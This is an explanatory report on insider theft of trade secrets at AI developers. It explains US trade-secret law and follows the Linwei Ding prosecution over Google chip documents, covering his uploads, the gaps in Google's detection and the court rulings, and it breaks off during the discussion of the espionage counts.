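# Insider trade-secret theft cases at Google, xAI and other AI developers

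## What counts as a stolen AI trade secret?

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Owners do not register trade secrets as they do patents, and the law protects the information only while it stays secret. AI developers hold a great deal of such information, and the people best placed to take it are insiders: employees, contractors and others with authorised access to a company's buildings, systems or files. Since 2024, federal prosecutors and the companies have brought a series of cases over insider theft in US courts, including the prosecution of Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google. The criminal charges rest on the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave owners the right to sue in federal court.

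### What AI developers keep secret

Large AI models learn by processing huge amounts of text, images and code on thousands of chips at once. Google buys some of these chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), from another company and designs others itself, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). A chip's design documents record how its parts fit together and how software controls them. A competitor with those documents would still need a factory able to make the chip, but it could skip many of the experiments and dead ends that led to the design.

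Thousands of chips are of little use without software that makes them work as one machine. In the original indictment in *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), federal prosecutors described a Google program that ranks waiting jobs and assigns them to the hardware. A better program of this kind reduces the time expensive chips spend idle. A company that can buy chips but not design them might gain more from this software than from a chip blueprint, because it could train more on the machines it already owned.

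A competitor with a company's source code, the human-readable programs that train, run and serve its models, could reuse working tools or learn how the company solved a problem. Training methods include which data to use and in what order, which settings to choose, and which promising ideas failed. Much of this fits on a few pages or in an engineer's memory, so it is hard to guard or trace.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without paying for the research or computing that produced it, though the weights lose value as newer models appear. Weights are prominent in discussions of AI security, but they are not among the secrets in the four counts of Ding's first indictment. Those counts concerned two generations of TPU, Google's GPU systems and the software that manages both. Weights are also missing from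 the law firm Beck Reed Riden's list of the secrets in a 2025 complaint by the AI developer xAI against its rival OpenAI. xAI claimed the source code of its Grok model, its training processes and its cluster designs, as well as details of its cabling, cooling and supplier prices.

### The legal definition

Almost any kind of information can qualify. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* runs from formulas and designs to programs and business plans, in any medium. What matters is whether the information passes three tests, which federal judges in California and other western states can put to a jury in the words of the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction:

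- The information is actually secret. People who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

A novel combination of public facts can qualify as a trade secret, even if every fact in it is known. An employee's own skills and talents do not qualify, including those developed on the job. This exclusion matters in AI because engineers often move between rivals and take years of experience with them. Facts an engineer has memorised are still trade secrets if they meet the definition, so having copied no files is not in itself a defence. However, a case based on memory alone is hard to prove. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) cites Justice Department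 guidance to prosecutors that tangible evidence of copying helps against the defence that "great minds think alike".

A case can also fail on the first test. In July 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states threw out a damages award in a dispute between two technology companies because the trial judge had misinformed the jury about which side had to prove whether the secrets were readily ascertainable. The National Law Review reported the ruling in *A $40 Million Jury Instruction Error Sends Trade Secret Dispute Back* (2026).

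The law requires the owner of a trade secret to have taken reasonable measures to protect it, and this standard is not high. Courts look at whether employees signed confidentiality agreements, what precautions the company took, how it disclosed the information and how far the information had already spread. The Congressional Research Service describes a case about tyre-making machines in which the appeals court accepted that a jury could find Goodyear's measures reasonable. Goodyear had a fence, a security checkpoint, advance permission for visitors, confidentiality agreements and a ban on photographs. The court added that a company need not hide machines from employees who need them for their work. Prosecutors also do not have to prove that the secret never leaked. A company can therefore meet the standard with precautions that a determined employee could quickly get around. Ding's case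 included a dispute over whether Google had met it.

### How companies guard against insiders

Three technical controls recur in the court papers. The first, access restriction, limits who can open a file. The system verifies the user's identity, often with a second proof such as a code on a phone, and then checks whether the user's job requires the file. This keeps out most of the workforce but does not stop an engineer who needs the file every day from taking it.

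Data loss prevention software monitors files leaving a company. It runs on employees' laptops or at the edge of the company network and checks each transfer against rules about where the file is going, how large it is, and whether it carries a confidential label or contains telling phrases. When a rule matches, the software logs the transfer, alerts someone or blocks it, depending on how the company has set it up. If it only logs the transfer, the file still leaves, but an investigator can find the record later. The rules can also miss transfers, because text pasted into a new document may no longer carry the label the software looks for.

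With activity logging, a company records logins, badge swipes, downloads and uploads, and people or programs search the records for anomalies. According to the indictment, Google's system would raise an alarm if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another. Logs are useful for reconstructing what happened, but they prevent a theft only if somebody examines the right entry in time.

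Companies also use confidentiality agreements, training, and certificates in which departing staff promise that they have returned or deleted everything. xAI relied on all but the training in its complaint. These controls don't block uploads, but they help show that the company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, and they make it difficult for the employee to claim ignorance.

Nearly all of these descriptions come from parties who needed the controls to look adequate. To win a trade-secret case, prosecutors or the company suing must prove that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so neither has much reason to dwell on a control that was switched off or badly configured.

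### Theft, espionage and the civil claim

Prosecutors can charge the theft of one trade secret as two different federal crimes, and the owner can also sue. The table lists the main differences, based on the U.S. Code and, for the fines, a Congressional Research Service account.

| | Trade-secret theft (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Misappropriation (civil claim, section 1836) |
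|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors, with senior approval | The owner of the secret |
| Benefit to prove | Intended economic benefit to anyone but the owner | Intended or known benefit of any kind to a foreign government, its agent or a body it controls | None |
| Harm to the owner | Defendant intended it or knew it would follow | No proof needed | No proof needed for liability, but it affects damages |
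| Maximum for a person | 10 years; $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if greater | 15 years; $5 million, or twice the gain or loss if greater | No prison; damages and court orders |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | Greatest of $5 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss | Greatest of $10 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss | No fine; damages and court orders |

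For either crime, the defendant must have knowingly taken, copied, sent or received the secret without authorisation. Courts disagree about what the defendant must have known. The Justice Department's position is that the defendant need only have known the information was proprietary, meaning that it belonged to someone else. Some judges have also required knowledge that the information had the general attributes of a trade secret. No court requires the defendant to have known which security measures protected it.

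Both crimes depend on the defendant's state of mind rather than the result. For theft, prosecutors need not show that anyone profited or that the owner lost money. Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalties as the completed crime. For those charges, the information need not have been a real trade secret, as long as the defendant reasonably believed it was.

Unlike theft, economic espionage can be for a strategic or reputational benefit rather than an economic one, but it applies only if the intended beneficiary is a foreign government, its agent, or an organisation that the government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. A private company abroad does not qualify merely because of the country it is in. Judge Vince Chhabria, who presided over Ding's case, held in April 2025 that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft or received anything, as Courthouse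 News reported in *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025).

In the civil claim, the owner must show that someone acquired, disclosed or used a trade secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. Taking apart a product bought on the market and arriving at the same idea independently are both lawful. An owner who wins can recover its losses and the other side's unjust gains. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in additional damages. A judge can also forbid use of the secret, but cannot bar a person from a new job merely because of what they know. The owner must sue within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have with reasonable diligence. An owner who sues in bad faith may have to pay the other side's legal fees.

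Whether a trade secret counts as stolen depends heavily on intent and use. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer copies a file to her personal cloud account. The file describes how the company schedules work across its chips and meets the definition of a trade secret.

An employee may copy a file only to finish a task at the weekend, then delete it without showing it to anyone. She has broken company rules and may lose her job, but she has committed no crime, because she meant to benefit only her employer. The company could argue that the copying itself breached her duty of secrecy, but it would have little loss to show a court.

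Suppose she forgets about the file, moves to a competitor, and a year later uses a table from the file without thinking about whose it is. Her old employer has a good civil claim, because she used the secret without consent and had reason to know that she owed a duty to protect it. But a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she intended to injure anyone or knew that she would.

If instead she had already accepted the competitor's offer when she copied the file, and intended to give it to the competitor knowing this would harm her old employer, she has committed trade-secret theft. The crime is complete when she makes the copy, even if the competitor never opens it. If she meant the file for a computing centre run by a foreign ministry, the same copy is economic espionage, and prosecutors no longer have to prove that she expected to harm her employer. The company's logs would look identical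 in all four versions, so evidence of her purpose has to come from elsewhere, usually from messages, job offers, travel or what she did next.

### What each stage of a case establishes

A civil complaint sets out in writing what the plaintiff alleges the defendant did wrong, and filing it does not prove those claims. Early in a lawsuit, the judge may issue a temporary restraining order to prevent irreversible harm. According to the Justice Department's *Legal Terms Glossary*, a judge can do this immediately, without a hearing or notice to the other side, so the order is weak evidence of who will win.

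In a serious federal criminal case, a grand jury of citizens decides whether there is probable cause to believe a crime took place. It hears the government's evidence in private, and the suspect has no right to attend or send a lawyer. If the grand jury agrees with the prosecutors, it issues an indictment. An indictment deserves more weight than a complaint because someone other than the accuser has examined the evidence, but nobody has yet challenged that evidence.

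A guilty verdict means that twelve jurors, after hearing the defence, found every element of the charge proved beyond a reasonable doubt. For a completed trade-secret theft, one of those elements is that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Jurors normally give no reasons, so the verdict does not show which precautions persuaded them. A not-guilty verdict means that the government failed to prove its case, though the defendant may still have committed the crime.

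A guilty plea establishes only what the defendant admits, which can be far less than the charges. The best-known defendant before the AI cases was Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project. He faced 33 counts over about 14,000 files, according to Gizmodo. He pleaded guilty to one count, for stealing an internal tracking document, and was sentenced in 2020 to 18 months in prison, as CNN reported in *Former Uber self-driving car exec sentenced to 18 months in prison*. President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

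A judgment of acquittal is a judge's ruling that the evidence was too weak for any reasonable jury to convict on a charge. The Federal Judicial Center explains that the judge may enter one after the government presents its evidence or at the close of all the evidence, and may also reserve the decision. A judge who reserves the decision can later set aside a guilty verdict, as Chhabria did with Ding's espionage convictions in August 2026, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The ruling applies only to the charges it names. Prosecutors can appeal an acquittal that follows a guilty verdict because an appeals court could restore the verdict without a second trial, The Next Web noted in *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

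A dismissal ends all or part of a case without a trial. In a civil suit, the judge often dismisses because the allegations, even if true, would not amount to a legal wrong by this defendant. The plaintiff may try again with a better complaint if the dismissal is without prejudice, but cannot bring the same claim again if it is with prejudice. Even then, the facts may remain unresolved, because parties also agree to such dismissals when they settle, and prosecutors sometimes abandon cases. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against the Chinese state-owned Pangang Group companies, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The two sides had spent years arguing over questions such as whether prosecutors had properly delivered the summons, and no jury ever heard the evidence against the companies.

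## How did a Google engineer copy AI chip documents for nearly a year unnoticed?

Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google's offices in Sunnyvale, California. From May 2022 to May 2023 he moved more than a thousand internal documents to a personal cloud account. Google's systems logged the transfers, but the company did not notice them until late December 2023, after an outsider reported that Ding had been pitching his own start-up to investors in Beijing.

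A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, and Ding is appealing, according to Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

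The theft verdicts establish that Ding took trade secrets, but they do not confirm every detail of how he did it. Much of the sequence of events comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which replaced the original charges and sets out prosecutors' allegations. Most of the rest comes from an account of the trial in the online magazine The Wire China.

### From taking notes to uploading them

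Ding joined Google in May 2019 after working at two chip-design firms. He had signed the company's employment agreement in February and signed its code of conduct on his second day. His job was to write software that made GPUs run efficiently in Google's data centres. For this work, Google gave him access to confidential documents on the hardware, the software that managed it and the AI models that ran on it.

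The engineer took diligent notes from the start, according to The Wire China. He used the Apple Notes app on his work laptop to keep a summary of a self-help book, advice to himself on communicating with colleagues, and a great deal of material on Google's chips and networks. He also copied text and screenshots into his notes from Moma, Google's internal website. His lawyers told the jury that he did this to retain what he had learned at work. While the notes stayed on a company laptop, the habit would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary diligence.

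In August 2020 Ding began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China. Over the next year and a half the recruiter put him in touch with six companies there, with little success. One thought he had too little experience developing GPUs, and another worried that an engineer used to Google's in-house systems would struggle elsewhere. In April 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, who was looking for a chief technology officer. Ding and Yuan spoke by video in May.

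On 21 May 2022 Ding converted 129 of his notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a Google Drive folder in his personal account. He did the same in each of the next two months, by which time he had uploaded nearly 600 documents. Prosecutors later alleged that 55 of them were trade secrets. Yuan first emailed Ding about the job on 13 June, offering a salary of 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), a bonus and stock. Ding had started the uploads before he had a written offer, but he had been looking for work in China for almost two years.

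In August Yuan sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Moma and asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about it. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. When Yuan asked whether any of it was confidential, Ding answered that the documents were, but that knowledge stopped being confidential when a person left the job. He was wrong about memorised secrets, but his answer showed that he knew Google's documents were confidential. He had started copying them to his own account three months earlier.

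### Two start-ups in China

While still employed by Google, Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023. In December, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he began taking part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By February, he and Yuan had a plan to acquire many AI chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. They tried to raise between $5 million and $8 million. Several prominent investment firms met them in April, but none invested. One wanted more technical detail before it could judge whether the project was feasible.

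At about this time, Ding uploaded another batch of documents that prosecutors considered trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). His last upload to that account was on 2 May 2023. Chhabria later wrote that prosecutors presented overwhelming evidence that Ding made the uploads to benefit himself and the company he was forming, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

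That company was Zhisuan, whose name means "smart computing". Ding had resigned from Rongshu in late April. By 30 May, according to the second indictment, he had founded Zhisuan and was acting as its chief executive, although The Wire China dates its legal registration to October. Zhisuan proposed to sell software that spreads AI training across thousands of chips, similar to Ding's work at Google.

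On 30 May Ding also applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese incubator that takes a stake in the start-ups it accepts. The application required a product demonstration, and on 19 August he uploaded a video from his work laptop to his personal account and made it available to anyone with the link. Prosecutors alleged that the product in the video was Google's. Activity logs from the laptop recorded the upload and showed that a MiraclePlus executive watched the video three days later. Ding listed as a reference a Google vice-president who had never met him. Prosecutors said that Ding had created the email address he gave for this man, and that he installed a voice-changing program on his work laptop the day before a reference call was due. It is unclear whether the call took place.

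MiraclePlus accepted him, and on 20 November 2023 he signed 7 percent of Zhisuan over to it in exchange for investment. On 24 November he presented the company to investors in Beijing, claiming on one slide to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms of tens of thousands of chips. Five days later he sent colleagues a document about Google's platform that included the phrase "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

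### A closed case and an outside tip

Ding was still in China on 2 December when he uploaded 66 more files from Google's network, this time to a different personal account. Google's security staff noticed the upload and, because some of the files contained information about employees, suspected that he might be about to leave and recruit his colleagues.

On 8 December Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, interviewed Ding by video at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding, who was putting on his glasses as the call began, did not seem to be in the office. Ding said that he had no other job and was not looking for one, and that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work. Fuller closed the case after Ding signed what Google calls a self-deletion affidavit, which declared that he had searched all his devices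 and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from his job.

Ding's main personal account still held the documents he had uploaded over the previous year. Fuller did not know this, or about Rongshu and Zhisuan. He also did not know that a colleague who had been Ding's intern had scanned Ding's badge at the office that day, as she had on 4 and 6 December, to make it look as if Ding was at work.

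On 14 December Ding booked a one-way flight from San Francisco to Beijing for 7 January. That month he also downloaded the documents from his cloud account to his own laptop, Courthouse News reported in *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Back in California, he resigned on 26 December. Two days later Google's logs recorded him trying to open a series of internal documents, some of which he was blocked from viewing.

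Then someone outside Google, whose identity has not become public, told the company about the presentation in Beijing. The Wire China puts the tip late on 28 December, and prosecutors put it on or about the 29th. Google suspended Ding's network access within an hour. At 7:30 the next morning, he entered the campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. Half an hour later he deleted thousands of exported PDF files from his laptop, which the suspension had not prevented, then emptied the trash and removed the voice changer. Google locked the laptop remotely half an hour after that. The deletions did little to hide the copying, because the logs recorded them and copies remained in his cloud account.

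Google's investigators then searched the history of Ding's network activity and found the uploads. If they found them on 29 December, detection came 587 days after the first upload on 21 May 2022. Ding kept uploading documents for the first 346 of those days, and the files stayed in his account for the remaining 241 while he built a company.

Google collected Ding's laptop and phone from his home on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. At about 6 a.m. on 6 January, the day before his flight, 18 police officers and FBI agents arrived with a search warrant, broke down his door and took his passport. They questioned him in a car for about three hours without reading him his rights. A week after the search, the FBI obtained the contents of both cloud accounts under another warrant. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Chhabria's *Order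 Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (2025) barred prosecutors from using what Ding said in the car but allowed them to use evidence from his devices.

### How much did he take?

The number of documents grew as the case went on, and reports of it sometimes mix up files, pages and secrets.

| Stage of the case | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| First indictment, March 2024 | More than 500 files | Confidential files in Ding's main personal account |
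| Second indictment, February 2025 | More than 1,000 files | Confidential files in the same account |
| Trial, January 2026 | 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | All the documents prosecutors said he transferred in 2022 and 2023 |
| Trial, January 2026 | 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The documents prosecutors said contained trade secrets |

These figures are consistent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and its replacement both give minimums, and the later number is higher probably because investigators had eleven more months to go through the account. The 1,255 documents average about 11 pages each. Bloomberg Government reported from the opening day that Ding had transferred over 14,000 files, but "files" must be a mistake for "pages".

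Most of what Ding copied was therefore not part of the alleged theft of trade secrets. The 105 documents at issue were 8 percent of the total, or 17 percent of the pages. Prosecutors sorted their contents into seven categories:

- the inner workings of the TPU chip
- the design and performance of TPU machines and systems
- the software that runs TPUs
- the design and performance of GPU machines and systems
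- the software that runs GPUs
- a chip component for Google's SmartNIC, a network card that takes work off a server's main processor
- the software for that card

Jurors had to decide whether each document was a trade secret that Ding had stolen. In a motion after the trial, his lawyers said the jury had found 97 of 112 alleged secrets not proved, which would leave 15, as MLex reported in *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). The motion's total is seven higher than the 105 documents. This may be because jurors also voted on each of the seven categories as a whole, but this is a guess.

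Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the documents to anyone, or that he opened them after uploading them. The theft charges did not require proof of either, but without such evidence the case does not show how much a competitor could have gained from the files.

### What Google's controls did

The theft charges required Google to have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so prosecutors listed its controls at length in both indictments. Each control can be compared with what happened.

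According to the second indictment, Google's data loss prevention system monitored and logged "certain data transfers". Prosecutors did not claim that it blocked any. Matt Linton, a member of the Google security team that investigated Ding, testified that the main uploads raised no alarm because a program called WebProtect looked for context, such as identifiers showing who had written a document or which internal folder it came from. Ding's copying and pasting removed this context, so the files leaving his laptop looked personal. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reported similar testimony from a Google security manager.

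Prosecutors presented the method as a way to evade the monitoring, and it did evade it. But Ding had been pasting documents into his notes for years before he uploaded any, so he may have defeated the software partly by accident. That would be more worrying for Google than a deliberate plan, since any employee with the same habit could do it too.

Google logged employees' activity on its network, including transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. When investigators later searched these logs, they could reconstruct uploads from 19 months earlier. The same entries had been available on 8 December, when Fuller questioned Ding about the 66 files. Either nobody searched that far back, or whoever did failed to recognise what the entries meant.

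Google's "Impossible Location Signal" was supposed to notify the security team when an employee's badge and account appeared in different places. On 8 December, Ding was in China when he spoke to a Google investigator, but his badge was used at his California office the same day. The Wire China reported that his laptop's address should have revealed his location, but that Google did not flag the mismatch. Three weeks later, investigators watched camera footage of the building's entrance and discovered that someone else had been using his badge.

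The former intern testified that it was not uncommon for employees to swipe badges for one another after Google ordered staff back to the office in 2023. If so, badge records did not reliably show who was in the building, and security staff may have learned to ignore small discrepancies. That would not as easily explain overlooking a badge record that placed an employee in California while he was in China.

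Google told employees to report remote work from abroad and automatically restricted network access for those travelling to certain countries, including China. The restriction did not stop Ding from uploading files from Google's network while he was in China on 2 December. It mattered less for the earlier uploads, because he made the first batches between May and July 2022, before his long stay in China, and was back in the United States by late March 2023.

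**Need-to-know access.** Prosecutors said that only employees whose duties related to the subject could open the trade secrets. Bloomberg Government reported that Ding's lawyer told the jury Google had not reasonably protected the documents. Either way, Ding's job gave him access to them. On 28 December, the restriction did block him from some documents he had no permission to see.

Ding had promised in writing to keep Google's information in strict confidence, to use it only for Google's benefit and not to take on work that competed with its business. Google also required all staff to complete training on privacy and information security when they joined and periodically afterwards. These measures made it harder for him to plead ignorance in court, but they did not stop him from copying the documents. The affidavit of 8 December also relied on his word, even though he was by then under suspicion.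 After signing it, he remained an employee with network access for another three weeks.

Google also had guards, cameras, registered devices and two-factor authentication at login. Except for the cameras, these mainly protect against strangers and stolen passwords, but Ding was using his own account on the laptop Google had given him.

### Six million transfers a day

Google's security officials told the jury that the amount of data made Ding hard to spot. A system called Santa, which monitors employees' computers for bad behaviour, records about 3 trillion data points a day. Separate software that tracks uploads and downloads from company devices records about six million events a day. People can read only a tiny fraction of this, so the company depends on programs to select what employees review.

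With six million transfers a day, even a program that flagged only one in every 10,000 as suspicious would produce 600 alerts a day. If each alert took an investigator half an hour to check, the day's alerts would take about 38 people a full working day.

Ding's uploads were also extremely rare. Over the 346 days of his uploads, Google's software would have recorded about two billion transfers. If each of his 1,255 documents counted as one transfer, they made up about one in every 1.7 million. The software would also have raised roughly 208,000 alerts in that time. Even if it had flagged all of Ding's documents, they would have accounted for only 0.6 percent of the alerts. An investigator who opened 100 alerts at random would more likely than not have seen none of his.

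Statisticians call this a base-rate problem, because when the target is rare enough, even a selective test produces mostly false alarms. Google could have made the test stricter. Flagging one transfer in a million would cut alerts to six a day, which a small team could easily handle. But a program that strict needs strong clues to tell a theft from an ordinary upload, and the labels and folder names that might have supplied them were lost when Ding pasted the text into his notes. Labels may not have been very reliable anyway. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Google had marked even a cartoon image as confidential, Bloomberg Government reported. If companies label harmless material this way, a program that searches for the word "confidential" will raise more false alarms.

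However, the calculation makes the task look harder than it was, because it treats every transfer as a separate event. Ding uploaded 129 files to one personal account in a single day. A program that counted each person's uploads could have combined them into one alert without needing any labels. This works only if few other employees upload that many files to personal accounts on an ordinary day. That may not be true at Google, since Google Drive is the company's own product and many employees probably use it both at home and at work.

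Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work against insider threats had been "horrific", with "a lot of failures all the way around". He was judging from outside and did not have to weigh the burden of chasing false alarms. Google's witnesses had an obvious interest in blaming the volume of data and Ding's method of copying.

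Google's explanation is fairly convincing for May 2022, when Ding was one of a great many employees and nothing had drawn attention to him. It is much weaker for 8 December 2023. By then Google had linked him to a suspicious upload, and he seemed to be away from his office. The company needed only to search his transfers from the previous year and a half, rather than find one person among two billion transfers. It did that search in about a day after the tip.

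In Fuller's defence, 66 files and an employee who denied that he was leaving may have looked like a routine case, and fully searching every such case would take time. A quicker check for public mentions of Ding might have been enough. MiraclePlus had published a write-up of Ding's presentation on 25 November, the day after he gave it and 13 days before Fuller called him. The write-up named Ding, described his company and advertised his work on Google's computing platform.

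## What did the courts decide in the Google case?

The U.S. Department of Justice first charged Linwei Ding on 5 March 2024, two months after Google reported him to the FBI. The four counts of trade-secret theft did not require proof that a foreign government stood to benefit. Eleven months later, prosecutors added the accusation that one did, and it became the most disputed part of the case.

### From four charges to fourteen

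On 4 February 2025 prosecutors replaced the four counts with 14. They sorted the documents into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of theft and one count of economic espionage for each. All 14 counts covered roughly the same period, from the start of June 2022 to 17 April 2023.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's second indictment, prosecutors cited three documents to show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. On 17 November 2023 he circulated a presentation to staff at his start-up, Zhisuan, that cited Chinese government policies encouraging the domestic AI industry. In December he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that his product would help China match the computing infrastructure of other countries. Prosecutors said the Chinese state sponsors such programmes to reward people who bring home research and knowledge from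 abroad. An internal Zhisuan memo of 14 December described plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

All three documents date from at least seven months after the period in the charges.

Ding asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts. At a hearing in April 2025, the judge indicated that he was unlikely to do so, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Engineer Fails to Escape AI Espionage Prosecution* (2025) dates his written refusal to 11 June. Chhabria ruled that no government had to sponsor the theft or receive the secrets. He also found that prosecutors had alleged enough about Ding's intent, because a company memo about marketing to public universities and city governments suggested that Ding planned to provide services to the state directly.

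The judge wrote that it seemed "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government "as opposed to benefiting himself" through an opportunity it offered, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors would have to prove that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the government, not just China as a country. An engineer who hopes to strengthen China's AI industry might help its companies, its researchers and himself without meeting that test.

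### Were the documents trade secrets?

The trial opened on 12 January 2026 and lasted 11 days. Ding's lawyers accepted that he had taken notes and started a business in China. They mainly argued that the 105 documents at issue met no part of the legal definition of a trade secret.

They said that much of the technology was not secret because Google had already described it in patents. Information published in a patent cannot be a trade secret, but a patent need not include everything an engineer would want to know. Prosecutors said one category of documents contained instruction sets and "implementation level details" of the TPU chip. The patent argument could therefore have defeated the trade-secret claims for some documents but not others.

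Ding's lawyers also disputed the value of what he took. One of them, Lora Krsulich, compared the documents to one piece of a complex puzzle and said the value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government. Expert witnesses for the prosecution testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years to develop.

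Both claims could be true. A start-up with 2,425 pages of Google's documents would still need chips, money and a large engineering team to reproduce Google's system. But the law does not require the documents to be sufficient on their own. Saving a competitor years of trial and error would count as economic value, even if most of the work remained.

The dispute over reasonable measures was more awkward for Google. The defence said in closing arguments that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Some carried no confidentiality notice. Grant Fondo, another of Ding's lawyers, said of the company's labels, "No one seemed to know what the system was." Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) also gives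 the 160,000 figure but includes contractors in it.

Access for 160,000 people is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' claim that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees who worked on the subject. Few of those people could have needed chip documents for their work.

The figure does not settle the legal question, though, because the law sets no limit on how many employees may know a trade secret. Google could still cite its confidentiality agreements, guards and activity logs. Wide access matters more as a security problem, because each additional reader could copy the file.

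Prosecutors also had to prove what Ding intended. Assistant US Attorney Molly Priedeman told the jury that his copying followed his business activities, and that when potential investors asked for more technical detail, he uploaded more documents. Fondo replied, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," and told jurors that the government was asking them to speculate.

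Jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents were trade secrets that Ding had stolen. They deliberated for about three hours, or less than two minutes per document, and found him guilty on all 14 counts on 29 January.

Jurors convicted Ding on every charge even though, according to the later defence motion, they found 97 of the 112 alleged secrets not proved. If so, the remaining 15 were evidently enough to support a conviction in all seven categories, because each count covered a whole category. The jurors gave no reasons, so it is impossible to tell whether the other secrets failed because too many people could open them, because the contents were already in patents, or for some other reason. The guilty verdicts mean that jurors thought Google had reasonably protected at least some of the information in each category, but not necessarily that they thought well of its security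 as a whole.

### Why the theft convictions stood

In February Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to acquit him on all counts or order a new trial. The judge first rejected a separate motion claiming that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported in June. On 29 June he upheld the seven theft convictions and left the espionage counts for a later order.

Chhabria thought there was overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, which was the kind of intent prosecutors had to prove for theft. The job offer from Rongshu and the later plan for a supercomputer let prosecutors point to a selfish motive close to the time of the uploads.

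Fondo argued that Ding never used the documents. This did not defeat the theft charges, which required no proof of use, but it became more important at sentencing.

### When did Ding intend to benefit the Chinese government?

Ding committed economic espionage only if he intended or knew, when he stole the secrets, that the Chinese government would benefit. If he took them for his own use and only later thought of offering them to the government, he committed theft but not economic espionage.

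The judge read the evidence as showing that Ding was in a similar position. The dates below come from the second indictment and The Wire China's account of the trial, except for the download dates, which come from Courthouse News.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2022 to 17 April 2023 | Period covered by all the theft and espionage counts |
| April 2023 | Ding seeks money from private investment firms |
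| Early November 2023 | Ding meets Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and then officials of a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing |
| 17 November 2023 | Ding circulates the presentation citing Chinese AI policies |
| 24 November 2023 | Ding lists state-linked bodies among prospective customers at his pitch in Beijing |
| December 2023 | Ding prepares the talent-programme application, and Zhisuan's memo describes selling to government agencies |
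| December 2023 | Ding downloads the documents from his cloud account to his own laptop |

There was substantial evidence that Ding had dealings with the Chinese state in late 2023. His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputing company, and an industry ministry think tank. Zhisuan had signed an agreement with a research institute at a university in Sichuan to apply jointly for government research projects. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the evidence at trial showed that Ding intended to benefit two government-controlled entities by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and working on custom chips.

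But the uploads listed in the charges had ended more than six months before the meeting with Lingang, so prosecutors had to either show that Ding had the intent earlier or treat something he did later as a theft.

On intent, Assistant US Attorney Casey Boome argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived the plan to work with state bodies "even as far back as May 2022". At a hearing on 12 May 2026, he said it would be "remarkable" to hold that no rational juror could think Ding already had in mind what he did months later. Chhabria called this "too great a leap", according to Courthouse News Service's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. At a second hearing on 16 June, Chhabria said that evidence from September or October made it very hard to conclude that Ding had the intent in April.

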